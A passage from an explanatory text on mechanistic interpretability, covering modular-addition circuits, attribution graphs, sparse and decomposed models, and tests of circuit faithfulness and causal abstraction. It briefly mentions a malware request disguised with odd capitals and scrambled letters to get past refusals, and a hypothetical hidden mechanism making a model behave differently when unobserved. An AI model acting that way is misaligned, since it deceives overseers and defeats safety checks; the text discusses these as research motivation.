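where the sum runs over the frequencies. (The real network also gives each frequency its own weight.) A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, and for the right answer this happens at every frequency, because a + b − c is then a multiple of p.

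Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5. The sum is 8, so the right answer is 1.

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 or 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 3 or 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 or 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

With only k = 1, the right answer scores 0.38 higher than the closest wrong answers. Adding the other two frequencies increases this margin to 3.5, because the waves add up at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere. The extra frequencies matter more when p is large. With p = 113 and only k = 1, an answer that is off by one would score 0.998, almost as much as the right one.

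To calculate these scores, the network needs three identities from school trigonometry. Writing w for 2πk/p, they are

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

In the example with k = 1, the first line gives (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97), or about 0.62, which is the cosine of 8/7 of a turn. The third line is easy for a network to compute because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for each candidate, and ordinary weights can store them. The first two lines are harder because they multiply two numbers that both depend on the input, and the attention heads and MLP have to compute those products.

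### Evidence from weights, activations and ablation

Nanda and colleagues looked for these waves in the weights. They applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, to the vectors that the network assigns to its 113 inputs. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had a sizeable amplitude, and later parts of the network used five of those: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The weights that lead from the neurons to the logits also consisted almost entirely of these five frequencies. Approximating those weights with ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, left a remainder less than 0.55% as large as the whole.

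The activations also matched the identities. Along each of the ten directions, the neurons' combined activity rose and fell with a + b as the identities require, and a single cosine or sine explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of its variance. Most neurons depended on only one frequency. For 433 of the 512, a formula built from sines and cosines of one frequency, multiplied at most two at a time, explained over 85% of the variance in the neuron's activity. The network produces about 1.4 million logits across all inputs and candidate answers, and a weighted sum of five cosines explained 95% of their variance.

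They then replaced or removed parts of the computation and measured the loss. For comparison, a network that gave all 113 answers the same probability would have a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activity | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
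| Remove the ten directions from the neurons' activity | 5.27 |

Removing the ten directions made the network perform worse than guessing, while removing everything else improved its performance. This is strong evidence that the network relies on those directions. But the improvement also shows that the description doesn't capture everything the network does, since something beyond the five frequencies slightly harms its performance.

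Knowing the algorithm also let Nanda and colleagues detect progress during training that test accuracy had not shown. They took earlier versions of the network, removed the five frequencies from the logits, and measured the loss on the training pairs. If the network had only memorised those pairs, the loss should barely rise. Instead, the increase in loss grew between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while the network still performed poorly on new pairs. So the network was gradually building the algorithm long before its test performance jumped. The jump came later, when a training penalty on large weights removed what was left of the memorised answers.

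The neurons are ReLU units, which do not multiply, yet their combined output contains the products in the first two identities. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues showed that the MLP produces these products, but not how. It argues that the neurons carry out numerical integration, which approximates a continuous total by adding many separate terms. In terms of the philosophers' A → B → C, the original account left one arrow unexplained, despite all the evidence on either side of it.

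### Another algorithm for the same task

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks with p = 59 and found that some of them used a different procedure. They call this the pizza algorithm, and use "clock algorithm" for the procedure that Nanda and colleagues described.

The pizza algorithm also begins with points on a circle, but it takes the point halfway between the two inputs instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the midpoints of 1 and 3 and of 12 and 4 both lie in the direction of 2, while the midpoint of 10 and 6 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All three pairs add up to 4 o'clock, and all three midpoints lie on one line through the centre. The network therefore only has to identify which line, or which pair of opposite pizza slices, contains the midpoint. This requires absolute values instead of products, and ReLU units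 can compute absolute values easily because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z).

The method has a weakness. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the two sums differ. In general the midpoint gets closer to the centre as the inputs approach opposite sides of the circle, which makes the signal weaker. The score at one frequency becomes

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

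The second factor is the clock score, but the first depends on the difference between the inputs. With p = 7 and k = 1, the sums 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all equal 1 modulo 7. The clock algorithm gives the correct answer a score of 1 each time, while the pizza algorithm gives it 1, 0.62 and 0.22.

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the two algorithms apart, comparing an ordinary transformer with one whose attention weights were constant. With constant attention, the logit of the right answer depended heavily on a − b, as the pizza formula predicts, but in the ordinary network it did not. Averaging also treats the two inputs alike, so a small change to either should affect the output in the same way. The average cosine similarity between the two effects was 0.99 with constant attention and 0.33 in the ordinary network.

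They also reduced the input vectors of the constant-attention network to one circle at a time and compared the logits with both formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%. A researcher who knew only the clock algorithm might have taken 75% for a decent but imperfect fit. The network got 32.8% of the sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three, because pairs that are opposite each other on one circle may not be opposite on another.

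Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with attention between the two extremes. The algorithm changed quite sharply from pizza to clock as they strengthened the attention, and wider networks needed stronger attention before they switched. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of the networks with two to four layers, had input vectors that met the researchers' standard for a circle. The researchers left the algorithms of the remaining networks for future work.

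Later studies found more in common between the clock and pizza networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as carrying out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions. In one pizza network with p = 59, some neurons that responded to a number also responded to the numbers about four higher and four lower, so they narrowed down the answer without determining it. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) likewise argues that networks trained on this task tend to produce logits with a common geometric structure. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that the trigonometric account also fits an image-generating model that does modular addition with pictures.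 The clock and the pizza can count as one algorithm or two, depending on how much detail the description includes.

### Attribution graphs

Sines and cosines suit modular addition, but nobody knows in advance what the right components of a language model are. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic therefore used learned features. Their method builds a more readable stand-in for the model and traces how it processes one prompt.

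The stand-in replaces the MLPs with transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reproducing its own input. It therefore imitates a step of the computation, while an autoencoder only describes a state. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated MLP outputs at that layer and every later one:

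fₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ·xₗ)

ŷₗ = Σ Dₘₗ·fₘ, summed over every layer m up to l

Here xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, fₗ lists how active that layer's features are, and ŷₗ is the imitation of the MLP's output. JumpReLU keeps numbers above a learned threshold and sets the rest to zero. Training penalises both errors in ŷₗ and having many active features.

The replacement model is a rough copy. For an 18-layer test model, the best version had 10 million features and chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded prompts where the original was wrong or very confident. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add back the difference between the real and imitated MLP outputs as error terms. They also fix the attention patterns and the rescaling steps at their values in the original model. The corrected copy then produces exactly the same output as the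 original on that prompt.

Fixing these values also makes the direct effect of one feature on another a simple product:

effect = activation of the first feature × weight between them

If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.4, it contributes 0.8 to that feature's input. Each feature's input is the sum of such contributions, which the researchers draw as arrows in an attribution graph. A full graph can have millions of arrows, so they remove the parts with little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten while losing about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. They then group similar features by hand.

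*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, using 30 million features. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could do this by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then finding the capital of Texas, or by using a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. The graph showed a path from "Dallas" features through "Texas" features to "say Austin" features, and a second path from "capital" through "say a capital". It also had a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seemed to use both the two-step route and a shortcut.

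Researchers can use these paths to predict the effects of interventions in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. In a more demanding test, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain why the model named California's capital.

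Predictions about a sum in the same model were less exact, because the graph correctly predicted which path an intervention would disrupt but not which digit would result. For "36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues found one path that estimated the rough size of the answer and another that worked out its last digit, which together gave 95. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left most of the size path intact, as the graph predicted. The model then answered 98, as if the last-digit path had added 9 and 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give a last digit of 2, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91.

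### What the graphs miss

The error terms are the most visible gap. An error term has no inputs in the graph, so a path traced back to one stops there. On one example prompt, 61% of the influence on the output led back through features to the words of the prompt, and the rest began in error terms. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average reconstruction error was 21.7%. When a user disguised a request for malicious software with odd capitals and scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the graph could not show what had led the model to refuse.

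The graphs also leave out how attention patterns arise. In "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", an attention head can find the earlier "Sally" because it follows another "Aunt". The graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally" but omits the interesting step, which is how the head found it. Similarly, when the model answers "B" to a multiple-choice question, the graph traces the answer to the letter beside the right option but doesn't show how the model recognised that option.

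A readable path may exist only in the stand-in, not in the original model. On a prompt about Copenhagen, a stand-in with a separate transcoder for each layer had a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in the first layer. The result is easier to read, but if the original model builds up the concept over several layers, the graph leaves out those steps.

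Ameisen and colleagues tested this more generally by making the same change in the original model and in the corrected copy. The effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs were better at predicting which features affect each other. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model.

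The intervention checks also need careful interpretation. Researchers usually suppressed whole groups of features, tried several ranges of layers and reported the range with the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues note that their procedure guarantees agreement with the graph for some direct effects between features, so agreement on those effects is not evidence that the graph is right. They give more weight to changes in the model's answer, which the procedure does not guarantee.

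The researchers estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then they had found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The published cases are successes, so they show that such mechanisms exist but not how common the mechanisms are. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library, *circuit-tracer*, and a website for exploring the graphs, so anyone can now try further cases on open models. The library can also change features to test a proposed path.

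### Training models that are easier to read

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) object that a circuit built from learned features may reflect the researchers' choice of features as well as the model's own mechanisms. They train new models in which the vast majority of weights are zero, rather than translating an existing model into something readable. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so a researcher can follow them directly.

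Gao and colleagues find the circuit for a simple task by removing parts of the model until they have the smallest circuit that still performs well enough. VentureBeat's *OpenAI experiment finds that sparse models could give AI builders the tools* quotes their finding that these circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with similar training loss. Many of the neurons corresponded to natural concepts. The circuits also hold across inputs, not just for a single prompt, and some are small enough to draw on a whiteboard.

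The main drawback is the computation required. Sparse models take so much of it to train and run that Gao and colleagues think it unlikely anyone will ever train a leading model this way. Making the weights sparser also made the models less capable. And understanding a sparse model does not directly explain an ordinary one, which may do the same task differently, as Zhong and colleagues' networks did.

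It is also unclear how well the approach would work for complicated behaviour. Replying to Gao's forum post about the work, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the approach could scale to the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions, which presumably involve many more parts than two neurons and two attention channels. A circuit for one task may also describe its parts incompletely, because they can do other things on other inputs. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* therefore tests whether researchers can explain single weights over the whole range of training text, and uses a language model to automate the work.

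### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition also works directly with the weights, but it starts from a network that somebody has already trained. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders look for simple parts in a network's activations. Parameter decomposition splits each weight matrix into pieces that add up to the original:

W = u₁·v₁ᵀ + u₂·v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece detects one direction v in its input and writes one direction u to its output. The change ROME makes to edit a fact has the same form. A matrix can be split into such pieces in infinitely many ways, so the method looks for a split in which the network needs as few pieces as possible on any one input.

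In the mixed version of the small network, where a = x1 + x2, b = x1 − x2 and y = min(1, a + b), ablating a gave a misleading result. Splitting the weights by input instead of by neuron can help here. One piece adds x1 to both a and b. The other adds x2 to a and subtracts it from b. This second piece always cancels in a + b, so removing any amount of it doesn't change y. The first piece matters only when x1 is 1.

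To compare the two ways of splitting the weights, suppose a piece counts as unneeded only if the output stays right however strongly that piece is turned down. On the input (0,1), a is 1 and b is −1, so turning down only one neuron gives the wrong output, and both are needed. If we instead split the weights into pieces for x1 and x2, neither piece is needed on that input. Averaged over the four inputs, the network needs one piece when split by neuron and half a piece when split by input variable. The search would therefore choose the second split, which matches what the network computes.

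Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and colleagues developed the approach in 2025. They recovered known mechanisms in toy networks, but their first method took so much computation and depended so heavily on its settings that it was impractical for larger ones. A second version later that year was more robust and could handle slightly larger networks. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, from 2026, applied the idea to a language model and added the worst-case test described earlier. The approach still takes a lot of computation, because researchers have to learn the pieces of every weight matrix and learn to predict which pieces are needed for each input. They then still have to work out what the pieces and the connections between them mean.

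### Should researchers aim for complete accounts?

In late 2025, Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had shifted from ambitious reverse engineering to more pragmatic goals. It would choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, measure progress on tasks with checkable results, and prefer the simplest method that worked. The decision carried some weight because Nanda had led the work on modular addition, probably the most complete success of the ambitious approach. His team had already given autoencoders a lower priority.

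Results so far give some support to this choice. Nanda and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their analysis of a one-layer network had taken a great deal of manual effort. Attribution graphs can be used on much larger models but don't give a satisfying explanation for most prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) rates the scalability of mechanistic methods as medium to low, because researchers have to repeat causal tests across all of a model's components.

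Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues for pursuing deep understanding. The company develops interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the answer. It argues that biologists have learned a great deal about living things despite imperfect measurements, while researchers can inspect every weight of a network and repeat any experiment. It also expects language models to do much of the tedious work of labelling parts. Goodfire guesses that fewer than 150 people work on interpretability full time, so progress may be slow partly because so little effort has gone into it.

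Full access to the weights helps researchers measure a network's computation, but they still have to work out how to summarise it. Goodfire also argues that models tend to converge on concise, meaningful structures. If they do, researchers can reuse what they learn from one model on the next. Sawant and Krejčí say that attempts to understand language models would be practically doomed without such shared circuits. The evidence from modular addition is mixed, because networks trained on the same sums can share an abstract strategy but carry it out in different ways.

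The dispute also depends on what the explanation is for. A developer who wants to fix a known fault needs to understand only the part that causes it, and can test whether the fix works. Ruling out a hidden mechanism, such as one that makes a model behave differently when nobody is watching, is much harder. Researchers can't do this with a partial account unless they can also put bounds on what the unexplained part might do, and the error terms in attribution graphs are still far too large to allow that. Pragmatic researchers can reply that they may be able to detect such behaviour without a full explanation. But a detector developed on known examples may miss a mechanism that works differently, which is the strongest reason to keep pursuing complete accounts even though most are still out of reach.

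## Testing a proposed mechanism

An incomplete account of a network can still be right about the part it covers. Researchers test it by changing the network and comparing the result with what the account predicts. An account that identifies a circuit predicts that the network can do a task without the components and connections outside the circuit. An account that describes an algorithm specifies what each part computes, so it also predicts how the output should change when a researcher alters an intermediate value.

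### Three criteria for a circuit

Wang and colleagues judged their 26-head circuit by three criteria. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the full network's behaviour after researchers ablate everything outside it. It is complete if it contains every part the network uses for the task, and minimal if it contains no unnecessary parts.

The small network with y = min(1, h1 + h2) shows why faithfulness is not enough. If we set h2 and h3 to 0, the output is h1, which equals x1 on every input. A circuit containing only h1 is therefore perfectly faithful, although it leaves out one of the network's two routes. To detect such omissions, Wang and colleagues removed the same components from the circuit and from the full network, then compared the results. Without h1, this circuit outputs 0, while the full network still outputs x1 through h2, so the circuit is incomplete. A circuit of h1 and h2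 matches the full network whichever of its units we remove.

If we tested minimality by removing one component at a time, we would wrongly reject this second circuit, since removing either h1 or h2 alone changes nothing. Wang and colleagues therefore counted a component as needed if removing it makes a difference after some set of other components has been removed. By this standard h1 is needed and h3 is not, because removing h1 makes a difference once h2 is gone. But both completeness and minimality now depend on subsets of the circuit, and a circuit of 26 heads has too many subsets to test them all, so researchers can only search for the ones that look worst.

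Faithfulness is easier to measure. For the indirect-object task, researchers report

faithfulness = circuit's logit difference ÷ full network's logit difference

Wang and colleagues' circuit scored 87%, or about 3.1 out of 3.56.

### How the ablation changes the score

That 87% depends on the experiment as well as the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed this by varying the ablation. Wang and colleagues had replaced the heads outside the circuit with their average activations over sentences with three unrelated names. When Miller and colleagues cut individual connections instead of whole heads, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning the circuit typically preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. This is a problem for the original result because the hypothesis specifies connections, so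 cutting connections tests it more directly. The score fell when they replaced whole heads' activations with those from another sentence instead of an average.

The circuit's score also depends on whether we average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so averaging first gives the circuit a score of 100%, even though it matches the model on neither prompt. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. In the real circuit, the middle half of the scores for individual prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. Scores that extreme can occur when the full model barely prefers either name, which makes the denominator close to zero.

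Some of this sensitivity is reasonable, because the ablation helps define the task. Averages over similar sentences still carry the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to select the right name. Zeros remove that information, so the circuit must supply it as well as select the name. In another test, a model had to recall which of three sports an athlete played. Its accuracy was about a third, as expected from guessing, when every component was replaced by its average, and zero when the replacement activations came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, because those carried the wrong answer.

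Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method, so scores from different papers are hard to compare. They recommend matching the ablation to the claim and reporting the worst cases along with the average.

### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, used statistical tests instead of judgement to decide whether a circuit's score was high enough, and applied them to six published circuits. Two came from transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs, and both passed every test. The other four came from trained models. These include the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence, for example by following "Durs" with "ley" if "Dursley" appeared earlier, and the docstring circuit, which predicts the next variable name in a description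 of a Python function.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A circuit passes the equivalence test if it scores higher than the full model on about half of the prompts, and the researchers allowed anything from 40% to 60%. The test ignores the size of the differences. A circuit that scored 10 too high on half of the prompts and 10 too low on the rest would pass, while one that scored 0.01 too low on every prompt would fail.

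To test independence, the researchers ablate the circuit and check whether the remaining model's scores are still related to the full model's. If they are, the circuit omits something relevant. To test minimality, they compare the effect of removing each connection in the circuit with that of removing a connection from a random path they added to it. A connection counts as unnecessary if removing it has no more effect than removing one from a random path.

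Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about 20% of those in the indirect-object circuit, without making either circuit less faithful. But their minimality test removes one connection at a time, so it would also classify h1 and h2 in the small network as unnecessary. Wang and colleagues deliberately included backup heads in the indirect-object circuit, which may explain why some of its connections appear unnecessary.

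The indirect-object and greater-than circuits failed the ideal tests, but they were more faithful than most random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so they are far from arbitrary.

The equivalence and independence tests assume that the circuit is ideal and reject it only if the data provide enough evidence against this. A circuit can therefore pass because the researchers tested too few prompts. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real failure.

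### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction tests what the parts of a circuit compute, which the tests above do not. Researchers make corresponding changes to the network and to a simpler algorithm, then compare the two. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed the theory in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), partly to guard against "just-so" stories unconnected to a model's real workings.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and a researcher thinks it first computes S = x + y and then adds z. The researcher picks out a group of neurons as the place where the network stores S. The test needs two inputs, a base and a source:

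1. On the base (1,2,3), the algorithm computes S = 3 and outputs 6.
2. On the source (4,5,6), it computes S = 9 and outputs 15.
3. If the researcher runs the algorithm on the base but sets S to 9, it outputs 9 + 3 = 12.
4. The researcher then runs the network on the base, replaces the neurons' activations with those from the source, and checks whether it also outputs 12.

An output of 6 would suggest that the network doesn't use these neurons, while an output of 15 would suggest that they already hold the full total. The swap is activation patching, but the algorithm now predicts the exact result. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs on which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

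Because each number in the source is 3 higher than in the base, this pair of inputs cannot rule out that the neurons hold y + z instead. If they did, the swap would give 1 + 11, which is also 12. With (4,5,10) as the source, S still predicts 9 + 3 = 12, but y + z predicts 1 + 15 = 16. Researchers therefore need many pairs, including some for which rival algorithms predict different outputs.

After a successful swap, the network treats x + y as 9 although the inputs are 1 and 2. Millière and Buckner note that mainstream philosophical theories require a representation to carry information, influence behaviour and be capable of being wrong in this way.

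An intermediate value may also be spread over several neurons. In the mixed version of the small network, a = x1 + x2 and b = x1 − x2, so neither neuron holds x1. A researcher can apply an alignment map, which rewrites the activations as

(a, b) → ((a + b)/2, (a − b)/2) = (x1, x2)

then swap the first number and reverse the map to get back to a and b. Distributed alignment search (DAS), described earlier, uses training to find a map like this one. The map here is linear, as researchers usually require.

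### Causal scrubbing

Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed a related test, causal scrubbing, in 2022. In an interchange intervention, researchers usually insert a different value and predict how the output will change, whereas in causal scrubbing they insert an activation that should be equivalent according to the hypothesis and predict that the output will stay the same. If some neurons hold only x + y, their activations for (1,2,3) and (0,3,8) should be interchangeable, so copying them from the second input into the first should leave the output at 6.

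Now suppose the hypothesis is that the neurons record only whether x + y is odd. Scrubbing could use (4,5,6) as the replacement, since the sums 3 and 9 are both odd. If the neurons hold the sum itself, the output becomes 12 instead of 6, and the hypothesis fails.

The full procedure also replaces the activations that are irrelevant under the hypothesis, separately for every path through the network. Miller and colleagues describe it as rigorous but often impractical, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers and 12 MLPs, and a path can go through or around each of them, which gives 2^24 (about 17 million) paths even if we treat all the heads in a layer as one component.

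The two tests catch different mistakes. If the network ignores some neurons, swapping them never changes the output, so a false claim about what they hold can pass scrubbing. An interchange test exposes the mistake, because the output stays at 6 when the algorithm predicts 12. Scrubbing can check a claim that some other part of the network is irrelevant, but an interchange test of S alone can't, because it leaves the rest of the network running normally.

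An uninformative hypothesis can also pass scrubbing easily. If the hypothesis is only that the output depends on the entire input, no two inputs are interchangeable, so there is nothing to swap.

### Many explanations can pass

More than one explanation may pass all these tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to search exhaustively, so that they could count the explanations that pass. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or".

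They searched in two ways. Starting from circuits, they found 85 that computed "exclusive or" perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They could assign logical operations to each circuit's neurons in 536 ways on average, giving 45,543 explanations in total. Starting from algorithms, they tried only two logical formulas. They found 159 places where the network matched one of them with 100% interchange accuracy, and each formula had some of these matches.

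A single neuron can have several interpretations because researchers have to choose the threshold above which an activation counts as 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 1 when both are 1. The neuron computes "or" if the threshold is 0.25, but "and" if it is 0.75.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. The first search undercounts because it leaves out the largest circuits. No network had exactly one explanation in the first search, and fewer than 2% did in the second. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

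We can't infer from these counts how many explanations a language model has. The small networks had only four basic inputs, so the tests could rule out few explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logical operations at once, the number of explanations for each fell as operations were added, up to about four. A language model has to do far more tasks, which may reduce the number of explanations, but it is also far larger, which may increase it, and nobody has shown which effect is stronger.

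Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because several can be about equally simple. It can also give the wrong answer, such as h1 or h2 alone when the network uses both.

### Matching any algorithm

The difficulty gets worse if the alignment map can be as complicated as the researcher likes. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm that agrees with it on ordinary inputs. The assumptions include that different inputs always produce different hidden activations, and that some hidden activation leads to each possible output.

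Roughly, such a map can succeed because it can do the computation itself. If every input produces a different activation, a powerful enough map can identify the input from the activation and calculate x + y. After the swap, the map needs an activation that makes the later layers output 12, and the second assumption guarantees that one exists. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the map performed, which is also a concern with large probes.

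In practice, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% interchange accuracy on the indirect-object task with language models whose weights were still random. They also matched the task's algorithm to the smallest models in the Pythia family, which cannot do the task even after training. In an earlier experiment on another task, the first layer was easier to match to the algorithms than later layers, but this difference disappeared with more powerful maps.

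The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps, and Sutter and colleagues agree that their result doesn't apply in that case. But there is considerable evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, which linear maps would miss, as linear probes do. Researchers must therefore either miss some real mechanisms or allow maps that can produce false ones, and they have no principled rule for how much complexity to allow. Promisingly, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training progressed, so the complexity a match requires may be informative.

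Others require an explanation to generalise. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats an explanation as a simplified model of the network, useful only if it predicts the effects of new interventions. This requirement would rule out a map that has merely memorised its training inputs, but not one that has learned to add x and y, which would succeed on new numbers even if the network never adds them. The requirement is therefore useful only if there is also some limit on what the map can compute.

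### Error bars for interventions

Even with a sensible map, researchers can test only a sample of inputs and swaps. Suppose a network agrees with an algorithm on 930 of 1,000 random pairs. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, a proposal from July 2026, shows how to attach a guarantee to that 93%. The researcher first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers, and defines a score between 0 and 1 for each test. A standard bound on the error of an average is then

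error ≤ √(log(2/δ) ÷ 2n)

where n is the number of tests and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. With δ = 0.05 and n = 1,000, the error is at most 4.3 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 88.7% and 97.3%. Getting within one point would take about 18,400 tests.

This bound assumes that the researcher chose n in advance. Many researchers instead stop when the results look good, which makes a lucky streak more likely to end up in the paper. Asiaee uses intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks the results. The simplest version is much wider, at 9.5 points either way after 1,000 tests. A better version works like a series of bets against each possible value of the true rate. If a value is correct, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 by betting against it is at most 5%, so the researcher can rule out any value if the bets against it reach $20. This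 version needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments.

For the indirect-object task, Asiaee copied the activations of 13 heads from clean sentences into corrupted ones, and established after 102 tests that this restored at least 90% of the logit difference on average. Copying the activations of just three heads met the same standard after 110 tests. Those three heads copy the name to the output, so their clean activations already depend on what the earlier heads computed. The result is statistically sound, but it doesn't show that three heads can do the task on their own. Asiaee also counts any recovery above 100% as 100%, which would hide the overshooting that Miller and colleagues found.

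Asiaee's method also shows how much a result depends on the interventions. A simplified version of a network that recognises handwritten digits kept half of the 512 units in one layer. It agreed with the original on 99% of tests when each retained unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but on only 69% when the chance was 50%. It met a 90% standard after 64 tests at the lower chance, but never met it at the higher one.

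### What a passed test supports

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates sampling error from three other problems: an explanation may fit the network badly, other explanations may fit equally well, or the measurement may be of the wrong thing. Asiaee's intervals address sampling error, and a low score reveals a bad fit. Neither helps with rival explanations or wrong measurements, and Asiaee acknowledges that a certified score does not show whether an explanation captures the network's real causal structure.

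If the adding network passes, the researcher can claim that swapping these neurons changes the output as S = x + y predicts, at the measured rate, for the inputs and map used. This establishes more than a probe or an ablation could, because it supports predictions about what particular changes will do. To claim that the network computes x + y first, the researcher must also rule out plausible alternatives, such as computing y + z first. To call this "the" algorithm, the researcher would have to rule out every serious alternative, and nobody can list them all for a language model.

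Sometimes no experiment can decide between two explanations of a network. Méloux and colleagues compare this with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same results. Physicists use whichever is more convenient. An engineer who wants to predict or control a network can likewise choose either of two explanations if they predict the same results for every intervention of interest. Their predictions may still differ for an intervention that nobody has tried, so the engineer would need to test an explanation there before relying on it.

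## Trying the methods on systems whose workings are known

Researchers have no known correct explanation of a language model to check theirs against, but they can test their methods on a system they already understand and see whether the methods recover what they know.

### A processor studied like a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced all 3,510 transistors and their connections, accurately enough for a simulation to run video games. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip as it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as a different behaviour, as if the chip were an animal.

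Engineers know what a good explanation of this chip looks like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out, for example by sending two numbers to an arithmetic unit and storing the sum in a register. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

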